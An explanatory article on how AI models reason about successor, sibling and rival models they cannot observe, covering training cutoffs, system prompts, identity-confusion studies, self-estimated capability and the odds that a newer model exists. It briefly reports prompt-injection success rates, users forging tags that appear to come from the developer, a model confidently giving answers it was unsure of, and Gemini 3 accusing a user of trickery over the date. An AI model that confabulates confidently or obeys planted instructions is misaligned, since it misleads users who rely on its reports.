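# How AI models should reason about newer and parallel models they cannot observe

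## How does a model come to know anything about other models?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often ask one model about others, such as which one to pay for, whether a newer version is out, or whether a rival's answer is any good. Some software also uses several models on one job, where a model has to judge another's work even if nobody asks its opinion. But a model's knowledge comes mostly from text that stops at a fixed date, and developers release new models more often than they move that date forward. Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, has training text up to May 2026. By mid-November of that year, Anthropic had released Fable 5, Opus 5 itself, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, all too late for that text to cover their launches.

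### Training, the cutoff and the system prompt

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that text well. As a by-product, the model learns facts about the world, including facts about other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models among its training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, which developers also use to make small models from large ones. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's habits and mistakes without any label identifying their source.

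In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples and graded attempts, until it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a certain character. Anthropic uses this stage to instill the values in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its long description of how it wants Claude models to behave. Post-training is cheaper to repeat than pretraining, so several releases can share one pretraining run. The engineer Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, estimated that all Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 up to August 2026 share one. A model with a higher version number therefore doesn't necessarily have more recent knowledge.

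The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or no text. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 as the end of both the model's training data and its reliable knowledge. Shankar tested such dates with eight-option multiple-choice questions about events on particular days, and looked for the point where a model's errors rose. The increase is gradual, partly because training data holds less about recent events than about older ones. Oddly, Opus 5 seemed to know nothing more than earlier models with a January 2026 cutoff, and questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar calls all of this estimation, but it is still a reason to treat a published cutoff as the latest date a model might know about and to expect thin knowledge for some months before it.

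When asked about something past its training cutoff, a model can abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know, or confabulate, by making a fluent, specific statement without the knowledge to support it. A model is well calibrated when the confidence it states matches how often its statements are true. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

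The system prompt is a block of instructions and facts that the developer, or a business deploying the model, places before a conversation, and it can include information from after the model's training cutoff. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company puts one at the start of every conversation in its own apps, partly to supply up-to-date information about its models. It doesn't do so on its API, the service through which other businesses build Claude into their products. The same model can therefore have a current list of Anthropic's models in the apps but lack one when used through the API.

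### Successors, siblings, peers and unseen models

Anthropic's releases in the second half of 2026 include an example of every relation between models that matters here. On November 9 the company released two products that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. The two are siblings, meaning models of the same developer and generation. They are unusually close, since most siblings, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, are separate models.

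A successor is a later model from the same developer that replaces or surpasses an earlier one. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24 and its successor, Opus 5.5, on September 22. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as a major step up that costs 40% less to run. A peer is a model from the same period by another developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a peer of Opus 5.5.

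An unseen model is one that the speaking model's training data contains little or nothing about. It can be older than the speaking model. Fable 5 came out on June 9, six weeks before Opus 5, but after Opus 5's training text ended, so that text doesn't cover its release. If Shankar's estimate is right, the gap is even wider. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a January 2026 cutoff for Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 upgraded, so Opus 4.8 must have come out after that. Opus 5's pretraining data may contain almost nothing about its own predecessor.

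### Six channels

A model can get information about another model from training text, post-training, the system prompt, web search, a user's statement, or the other model's own outputs. Most of this is secondhand knowledge, meaning what somebody has told the model rather than what it can check from the other model's outputs or test results.

**Training text** is the broadest source and goes out of date fastest. It mixes launch announcements with rumour, marketing and guesses about products that never appeared, since a crawler may collect pages that anyone can publish. Anthropic removes duplicates and runs classifiers over its data, but a false page can get through if it is unique and well written. After training, the model usually can't tell which page a belief came from, so it can't check the source.

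**Post-training** is much harder for an outsider to forge because the developer controls it, but it also goes stale because it too ends before release. Its typical error is to present the developer's intention as a fact. Anthropic says in the constitution that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. A Claude model that assumed every other Claude model follows the constitution would therefore be wrong by Anthropic's own account.

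**The system prompt** is more up to date, but only for a while. On September 1, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced Fable 5.1 as the newest model in the Claude 5 family and listed Opus 5 among Anthropic's most recent models. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. The prompts for Opus 5 have given at least three different line-ups, with the current Fable model listed first as Fable 5, then as 5.1, then as 5.2.

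A prompt can also get details wrong. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) quotes the company's own blog post as naming Opus 5 as the model that answers queries caught by Fable's safeguards. The post Anthropic published in June named Opus 4.8, when Opus 5 wasn't yet a product. Presumably somebody updated the name inside the quotation marks, so the description of the service is current but the quotation is false. A business that uses the model through the API can also write anything it likes in the prompt, including a description of an invented model.

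**Web search** can find information newer than both the model's training cutoff and the last edit to its prompt, but it can also return old pages. The current version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. An older copy lists Fable 5.1 as the recommended model, at $10, and isn't marked as out of date.

Web pages can be hostile too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page or an email in the hope that a model reading it will obey. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a site with summaries of its models, that attackers given 15 attempts on one benchmark succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. That is a large improvement in resisting hidden commands, but the figures don't measure how often a model would believe a page that falsely says some model has a certain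 flaw, since such a page contains no command to resist.

**A user's statement** may be the most recent information a model has, but it is unverified. Users make honest mistakes about models, and the products make some of these mistakes more likely. A person who selected Fable 5.2 may be reading an answer from Opus 5 because the safeguards redirected the query, and will sincerely tell Opus 5 that it is Fable. Forgery is also easy, and Anthropic cautions Opus 5 that users can add text to their own messages inside tags that appear to come from Anthropic.

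**The other model's own outputs** are the only direct evidence in the list, provided they are authentic. Anyone could have written or edited a pasted transcript. Even a genuine conversation can contain outputs from several models, because people can switch models partway through and because the safeguards' redirection puts another model's words under Fable's name (in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, by Anthropic's figure for Fable 5). Saved outputs become outdated when the developer releases a new version. A model's self-reports about its identity, abilities or behaviour also need checking, because models are sometimes wrong even about their own names.

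### Does it exist, what can it do, how does it behave?

Someone who asks about Mythos 5.2 may want to know whether it exists, what it can do, or how it behaves. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Another model's existence is the easiest fact to check, using the developer's own records. Anthropic's Models API, a service that programs can query, returns an entry for every available model. A launch announcement found by search is nearly as good, and a current system prompt from the developer is usually enough. Training text can confirm that an older model existed but can't rule out a newer one. Even official lists are better evidence that a model exists than that it doesn't. The table of latest models in the overview has four entries and omits Mythos 5.2, which certainly exists. A model can also exist without being available to customers. Anthropic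 suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1.

To judge another model's ability, a model needs test results or a trial of the other model on the task at hand. Names and release dates are poor substitutes. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, yet Anthropic judged it no more capable overall and found it well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities. A model can search for published scores, but it needs to read them carefully. Anthropic notes that several of the GPT-6 Astra figures in its comparison of Opus 5.5 with other models are OpenAI's own. The software company Zapier ran another of the tests, AutomationBench, with no fallback model, so every safeguard intervention counted as a failure. Anthropic says this made Opus 5.5's score lower than it would be in practice.

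The weights have the same abilities in Fable and Mythos, but a user with a cybersecurity question can get much less from Fable. A description of what either can do should therefore cover the product as well as the weights.

The hardest thing to learn about another model is its behaviour, such as whether it lies under pressure, admits mistakes, refuses a harmful request or exceeds its instructions. A single conversation reveals little about this, because the interesting failures are rare and depend on the setting. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports that the same model, Sonnet 5.5, acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of a set of political answers when tested through the API, and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where a system prompt instructs it to be even-handed.

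The best evidence about a model is many observations of it under known conditions, such as the roughly 4,100 simulated sessions in which Anthropic looked for misleading behaviour in Sonnet 5.5. Extrapolating from related models is risky. MASK is a public test of whether a model will say something it believes is false when pressured to. Sonnet 5.5 resisted more often than the larger Opus 5.5 but less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Anyone who assumed that newer models are more honest, or that larger ones are, would have predicted a different order.

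Developers also extrapolate from one model to another when they think the two are closely enough related. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would show a similar level, "given that they are the same underlying model". That seems a fair inference about the weights, but it is weaker for the replies Fable users get on topics that trigger the safeguards, because another model may write them.

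### Why a sibling has no direct line

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same weights, but neither has access to the other's conversations. In each conversation, a computer runs the text so far through the weights to produce the next piece of text. This doesn't change the weights, so a conversation with Mythos 5.2 leaves nothing in them for Fable 5.2 to find.

Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share weights, they should respond to the same text in much the same way until a safeguard intervenes, so Fable has some basis for guessing what Mythos would do. But Fable can't learn from the weights who is using Mythos, what they asked, or whether Anthropic changed Mythos's safeguards yesterday. It can't even tell from them which of the two is running, because the weights are the same in both products. It can learn that only from text supplied from outside, which is presumably one reason Anthropic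 told Fable 5.1 in writing about its relation to Mythos 5.1. When a question about another Claude product goes beyond the prompt, Anthropic has Fable 5.1 suggest that the person "ask the Claude within that product".

Developers can connect models to each other. For example, an orchestrator, a model that divides a job among other models, sends them written instructions and gets written results back. These messages are also text, and the model that receives them still has to decide how much to believe them.

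## Do models know which model they are?

A model needs to know its own version to tell whether Opus 5.5 is newer. To tell whether Opus 5.5 is the better programmer, it also needs some idea of its own ability. In the name Claude Opus 5.5, Claude is the family, which all of Anthropic's assistants share. Opus is the tier, which indicates roughly how powerful and expensive a model is within its generation, and 5.5 is the version. Most models get the family right nearly all the time, but they are less reliable about tier and version.

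Testers usually leave out the system prompt when they ask a model who it is, because the prompt may contain the answer. Many use OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many developers through a single API.

### Getting the family wrong

Suspicions of plagiarism prompted early interest in the question. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to name OpenAI as its developer in a reply to a user, and answered a request for API details with a link to OpenAI. Some people concluded that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed overlapping training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) then examined 27 models for what it called identity confusion.

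Li and colleagues put together 77 questions, some of them in a language foreign to the developer, such as Chinese for an American model. A language model sorted the errors in the replies into six types: a wrong name, a link to another company's service, a claim to abilities the model lacked, a wrong or vague self-description, a false tie to a company, and a wrong creator. Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) made at least one error, and four of the six types occurred. Wrong creators made up 63.13% of the cases, and wrong or vague self-descriptions and false ties were also common. Wrong names and wrong links, which had caused the controversy over Spark, were almost absent. Spark now answered every identity question with the same correct introduction. Li and colleagues infer that developers had fixed the errors that got publicity.

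The 25.93% figure is mostly of historical interest. The testers stopped questioning a model at its first error, so the figure doesn't show how often any model erred. Their definition of a bad description also covered a model calling itself a state-of-the-art AI system without giving its version.

Many of the new models available by March 2026 still gave wrong names. The blog post *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a test of 102 models on OpenRouter, which Claude ran. Each model received 56 requests, mostly questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, along with greetings such as "hi". A program then searched the replies, and the reasoning that some models write out beforehand, for the names of other models and companies. In the post's results section, 38 models identified themselves as another model at least once. The introduction says 36, but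 38 must be correct because the post counts 64 models that always identified themselves correctly.

Error rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 39%. Kimi sometimes introduced itself as Claude when the only message was "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT on one prompt and naming DeepSeek as its developer on another.

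Some models also got follow-up questions about how they knew their identity and what they would think if told their real name. Kimi K2.5 said in one run that it would be sceptical, and in another that it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus accepted its real name at once, but a model that readily accepts a true correction might also accept a false one.

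A larger sweep in August 2026 tested for this in 190 models. It took more care to exclude hidden system prompts, which some hosting companies add without telling the user. The tester sent a message of a single token, the small unit of text that models process, and checked how many input tokens the host counted. A message like "hi" should come to ten at most, including the standard formatting around it, so a higher count meant the host had added something. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 180 had at least one host that passed, and the tester ran another ten independently. Each model stayed with one host throughout, so that OpenRouter couldn't switch to another without notice.

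Each model answered eight short questions five times in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese), for a total of 320 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the name from each answer. Across all models and languages, about 8% of the answers gave a name that didn't match the model's official one, and about 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. A few models did this constantly, but the median model did it in less than 1% of its answers, or at most three times.

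The share of models with at least one error was 37% in March and about 60% in August, but this doesn't show that models were getting worse. The August sweep collected nearly six times as many answers from each model, in more languages, so it was much more likely to find a rare error.

The August sweep also included a test of suggestibility, in which each model was asked whether it was some other model. The questions used the names of ten real families (leaving out the model's own) and, as a control, three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. A model that agrees it is Solace will probably agree to any name, so its agreement that it is Claude means nothing. Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none agreed that they were Mistral or Llama. If models just tended to say yes, they should have accepted Mistral about as often as Qwen, so models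 must mistake some names for their own much more easily than others.

### Getting the tier and version wrong

The August sweep counted an answer as correct if the family was right, so a Claude Haiku that called itself Claude Opus would have passed. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) sought more specific answers by asking the latest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" through OpenRouter, with no system prompt. The models could give several guesses with a probability for each, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. This made the test fairly generous, since a model unsure whether it was Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 could name both.

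The models identified themselves by family, as Claude or ChatGPT, but not by tier or version. A Claude model couldn't identify itself as a Haiku, a Sonnet or an Opus, or distinguish whether it was Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so the details may change with more careful work. But they fit what users have seen. In the forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity had selected Claude Opus and got replies naming Claude Sonnet 4. Later the same user consistently got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model in the same family.

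A model that doesn't know its name might still have a good idea of its ability. To test this, Variengien had models estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The index exists because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near 100%. A plain average of scores would favour models that had taken easy tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this with a method similar to one from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. It puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives the formula as:

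expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the formula gives a score of 50%. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

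A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the known benchmark scores, which came from 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. This works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so a model's score on the resulting scale is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score can mislead, for example when a developer has trained a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or when a model is excellent in one narrow field and weak elsewhere.

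In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2 presumably scores higher than Fable 5.1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and mentions that two top the index, evidently the two in the title.

Variengien found that Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, even though Haiku 5.5 is the lowest tier of Anthropic's current line. Recent models generally rate themselves too low.

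Suppose a model with a true score of 164 rated itself equal to GPT-5, which scored 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. If that still holds, the 14-point error would lead the model to underestimate the length of the tasks it could complete by a factor of about seven.

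The similarity between Fable's and Haiku's estimates is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the low estimates themselves. A model with a fair sense of its ability could still pick a number that is far too low if its training text contained only the scores of older models. But if both models had misunderstood the scale in the same way, Fable's estimate should still have been well above Haiku's.

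Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and let them write and run code to test themselves. The models barely changed their estimates, even though in principle they could have identified themselves by finding a benchmark with published results, trying the questions, and seeing which known models had done about as well. Most of the change came from models finding their own knowledge cutoff and concluding that they must have come out later, rather than from measuring their performance.

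The choice of tests may be part of the problem. A benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so a strong model that solves every easy problem it tries learns only that its ability exceeds their difficulty. This is a guess, and Variengien offers a more general explanation. Current models go through millions of rounds of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt hard tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They seem to have no memory of this that they could use to describe themselves. Training changes the weights to make the model better at such tasks, but doesn't require it to be able to report what it can do. A model's picture of itself may instead come mostly from text about the leading models of the past. Fable and Haiku would then give similar estimates because they had learned from similar text.

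There is a little other evidence of hidden ability. For example, *capability self knowledge as an alignment property* reports a small test in which models gave themselves less than a 1% chance of solving multiplication problems that they then solved. But several leading models have been overconfident about their chances on particular tasks, and more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. Predicting success on a task is a different skill from judging how one compares with other models, so a model could overestimate its chances on a task and still underrate itself relative to other models.

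### Where the wrong names come from

A model can identify itself correctly even when the product is labeled as a different model. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, mentions news from September 2026 that some Chinese providers had been sending their users' requests to Anthropic's models without the users or Anthropic knowing. Anyone who got the answer "I am Claude" from such a service would have thought the model was confused, when it was correct.

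Resellers also substitute cheaper models for expensive ones. The blog post *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜* (数字生命卡兹克, 2026) describes an audit of 17 API resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. The audit found several suspected swaps. In one type of case, the customer paid for GPT-5 but the replies looked more like those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

Users can check for a swap without asking the model its name. The same article reports that Tomáš Bruckner, a researcher in Prague, repeatedly asked 165 models for a random number from 1 to 100. The answers were far from random and differed between models. Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47. Combined with answers to similar questions about random colours, animals or cities, the pattern can serve as a fingerprint. If a service sold as Kimi calls itself Claude and has Claude's fingerprint, somebody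 has probably swapped the model. If it has Kimi's fingerprint, the model is giving the wrong name.

Swaps can't explain most of the errors in the sweeps. The August sweep tested Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 directly through Anthropic as well as through OpenRouter and Amazon, and the error rates were about the same. (Through Google's service, Opus 4.8 erred significantly more often, for reasons nobody has explained. So how a host runs a model may also have some effect.)

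Li and colleagues tested whether the confused models of 2024 were copies of the models they claimed to be. They gave the models the same questions and counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Versions of the same model had similar counts, while a confused model's counts were generally far from those of the model it claimed to be. They concluded that the cause was hallucination, the common word for confabulation, and not reuse.

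That comparison can show that a model isn't ChatGPT with a new label, but it can't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could learn to call itself ChatGPT and still write differently overall. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked similar on one set of questions and different on another.

A simpler explanation is that the training text is full of other assistants. For a while after ChatGPT appeared, it was almost the only example of an AI assistant, so models trained to act like assistants tended to call themselves ChatGPT. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* adds that models with training text from before 2022, and no name in their later training, will claim to be Siri or Alexa. As more assistants entered the text, models had more names to choose from. This fits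 models without any settled identity, such as Perceptron Mk1, which gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers in the August sweep and claimed more than a dozen different identities.

General web text explains Kimi's wrong names less well. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100% of the time, whereas web text should have produced more variety, and certainly some ChatGPT. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The accusation and the consistent name support each other, but they don't prove distillation, since text written by Claude also reaches the web and can enter training data unintentionally. A wrong name isn't always a sign of distillation either. If it were, Sonnet 4.6's answers in Chinese would mean that Anthropic had trained it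 on both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Records of the training data would settle the matter, as would training two otherwise identical models, one with Claude's outputs and one without.

The clearest evidence comes from changing the language of the question, which leaves the model's weights the same. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models never did so in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Qwen's pattern suggests that training a model on its name works best in the developer's main language and carries over imperfectly to others. If that were the whole explanation, Opus 4.8 should also have given wrong names in Korean and Russian. Chinese text probably contains so many examples of DeepSeek and Qwen that a Chinese question makes those names more likely.

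None of this explains why a model that reliably calls itself Claude doesn't know that it is Opus 5.5. The missing system prompt matters most here. The programmer Willison reproduces an Anthropic prompt containing "This iteration of Claude is Claude Opus 4", and remarks that system prompts often read like a list of things a model got wrong before being told otherwise. A model given such a prompt can read its tier and version there. A prompt can also replace the model's identity, which may be why another Antigravity user who asked the same question got the answer "I'm Antigravity".

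A model has to guess which model it is when the prompt doesn't say, and its training text and the language of the question influence the guess. Having to guess can cause practical problems. In *Please Let Models Know What Version They Are!*, a developer on OpenAI's forum describes a plugin that worked with the stronger settings of a model but not with the fast one, GPT-5.5 Instant. The developer wanted Instant to recognise itself and tell users to switch. But when the developer added instructions allowing Instant to give up, the stronger models began giving up too, presumably because they couldn't tell that the instructions weren't meant for them.

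## Can a model work out that a newer model probably exists?

A model that has not been told of a successor can still infer that one probably exists from its training cutoff, today's date and how often its developer releases models. The models Variengien prompted made part of this inference when they worked out their own cutoff and concluded that they must have been released after it. Without such prompting, many models answer as if no time had passed since their training.

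### The odds of a successor

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company launched Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Opus 5 on July 24. The gaps are 70, 42 and 57 days, or about 56 on average. The simplest assumption is that a launch is equally likely on any day, with a chance of 1 in 56. The chance of still having no successor then shrinks by the same fraction every day, which gives this formula, where t is the number of days since the model's own release:

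chance that a successor exists = 1 − e^(−t/56)

The formula gives a probability of about 80% after 90 days and 96% after 180. The next model in the series, Opus 5.5, provides a small check. It came out on September 22, 60 days after Opus 5, when the formula gives 66%.

A model usually doesn't know its own release date, so it has to start from its training cutoff and allow for the lag between cutoff and release. Anthropic publishes its models' training cutoffs, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (Anthropic, 2026) give the launch date of Fable 5.2. For other developers, *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) collects dates and links each model to a document from its developer. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the lag below runs from the last day of that month.

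| Model | Developer | Training text ends | Release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 54 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | January 2026 | May 28, 2026 | 117 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 126 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | February 16, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 143 |
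| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | August 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 158 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | February 1, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 192 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | August 2024 | April 5, 2025 | 217 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 384 |

The median lag between a model's cutoff and its release is 143 days. Suppose a model is 180 days past its cutoff and its developer releases models at the pace of the Opus line. If its lag was 54 days, like that of Opus 5, it has been out for 126 days and the chance that it has a successor is 89%. If its lag was 143 days, it has been out for only 37 days and the chance is 48%. A full year after the cutoff, the chance is more than 99% with the shorter lag and 98% with the longer one. So a model that far past its cutoff can be nearly certain it has a successor without knowing its exact lag, unless the lag was as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

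The lag also means that a model is out of date on the day it launches. Opus 4.8's training text ends in January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came out before Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had relied on its training text on launch day and named Opus 4.5 as the latest Opus, it would have been three versions behind.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The actual gaps between launches are much more regular than the formula assumes. Including the launches of Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) and Opus 5.5 gives five gaps, all between 42 and 73 days. If a launch were equally likely on any day, only about one gap in five would fall in that range. The formula gives a 41% chance of a successor after 30 days, when none of the five models had one, and 80% after 90 days, when all of them did, so its estimates are too high early on and too low later. Five gaps is a small sample,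 though, and a developer can change its pace at any time.

A model's training text also lacks the most recent gaps between launches, because they come after its cutoff. Text that ends in January 2026 covers the launches of Opus 3 (March 2024), Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which were 210 days apart on average. Using 210 in the formula instead of 56 lowers the chance of a successor to 35% after 90 days and 58% after 180. When a developer is speeding up its releases, a model that reasons correctly from its training text will still underestimate this chance.

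The answer also depends on what counts as newer. Anthropic's two sets of notes list twelve launches between February 5 and November 9, 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once, an average of one every 25 days. At that rate, there is a 97% chance of some newer Claude model after 90 days. But a new Haiku is not a replacement for Opus 5, so a model that says "there is probably a newer Claude" should say whether it means a better one.

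Even a model that doesn't know the date can estimate how likely it is that a newer model exists. Anthropic says it won't retire Opus 5 before July 24, 2027, a year after its release. If people used Opus 5 equally on every day of that year, the formula implies that about 85% of their conversations with it would take place after a successor came out. The real share is probably lower, because many people switch to the new model.

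### What date do models think it is?

When asked for today's date, models tend to give one close to the end of their training. Shankar compared models' answers with the cutoffs estimated from the multiple-choice quizzes about past events, and the two were fairly well correlated. (Shankar left out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API adds the true date to every request.) The correlation shows that models have some sense of when their knowledge ends, but also that they don't add the lag between that date and the conversation. The public couldn't talk to any of the models in the table above until at least about two months after its training text ended.

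*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find out where a model's sense of the date comes from. In the associative test, a model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If "was" is a more likely continuation than "is" or "will", that year is in the model's past. The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms. The declarative test asks the model for the current year in ten different wordings.

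Pretraining alone produces a good associative year. In 13 models with no post-training, it differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. The declarative year was far less stable before post-training. OLMo2-1B, a small open model with training data up to December 2023, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the request. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to all ten requests, and its average confidence in the year it named rose from 6% to 60%.

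The researchers then changed the post-training data to find the cause. When they removed every example containing a year or any other number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. When they instead added 200 to all such numbers, it answered 2223, although its verbs still switched tense at about 2022. Post-training had taught the model to answer consistently and had taught it which year to name, but had barely changed the sense of time it got from pretraining.

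Even the answer 2023 is a poor basis for inferring a successor. A model whose training data runs to December 2023 can't have had users that year, so it should have named a later one.

A model that is told the year can name it correctly and still write as if it were a different year. The researchers put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt of a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with such prompts. It named the target year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7%. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B named the target year every time, but its associative year matched in only 53.3% of cases. A model told that it is 2026 might therefore still write about the models of 2025 as future products. These tests used short phrases, so they don't show how often that would happen in a conversation.

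The two kinds of current year also seem to work differently inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal activity that affects the choice of tense, and swapping in the value from another year changed the verb accordingly. They found no such consistent mechanism for the declarative year. Editing a model's weights could move either year close to a target but barely changed the other. Developers therefore can't assume that correcting a model's stated date will also update the year that guides its choice of tense.

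On November 17, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 the date, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai announced the model the next day in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data went only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it could go online.

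Gemini 3 could have avoided this mistake without the internet. Its training data ran through 2024, and models are usually released some time after their data ends, so 2025 was a much more likely year than 2024 even before Karpathy said anything. Models have good reason to be wary of some things users tell them, but Karpathy's claim was more plausible than the model's own assumption.

### Why models place their cutoff too early

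A model has trouble locating the end of its training text because the last few months are thinly covered and can be hard to distinguish from the months after the cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years. When a developer launches a model, the announcement and first reviews appear within days, but most of the tutorials, comparisons and research papers that mention it come later. Training text that ends a month after the launch contains only the earliest coverage, so the launch seems minor or is missing altogether.

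Old text is also plentiful. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, the year that most often follows the word "In" is 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, although the data runs to December 2023. Even new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material, which can make a model's effective cutoff earlier than the collection date.

Anthropic's documentation indicates roughly how many months are affected. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Opus 4.6, this date is May 2025, three months before the training data ends. For Haiku 4.5, the gap is five months, from February to July 2025. For more recent models, both dates fall in the same month, such as January 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Shankar suggests that a new post-training technique might explain the change. At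 least the older models, though, should have guessed that their training data ended several months after their knowledge began to thin out.

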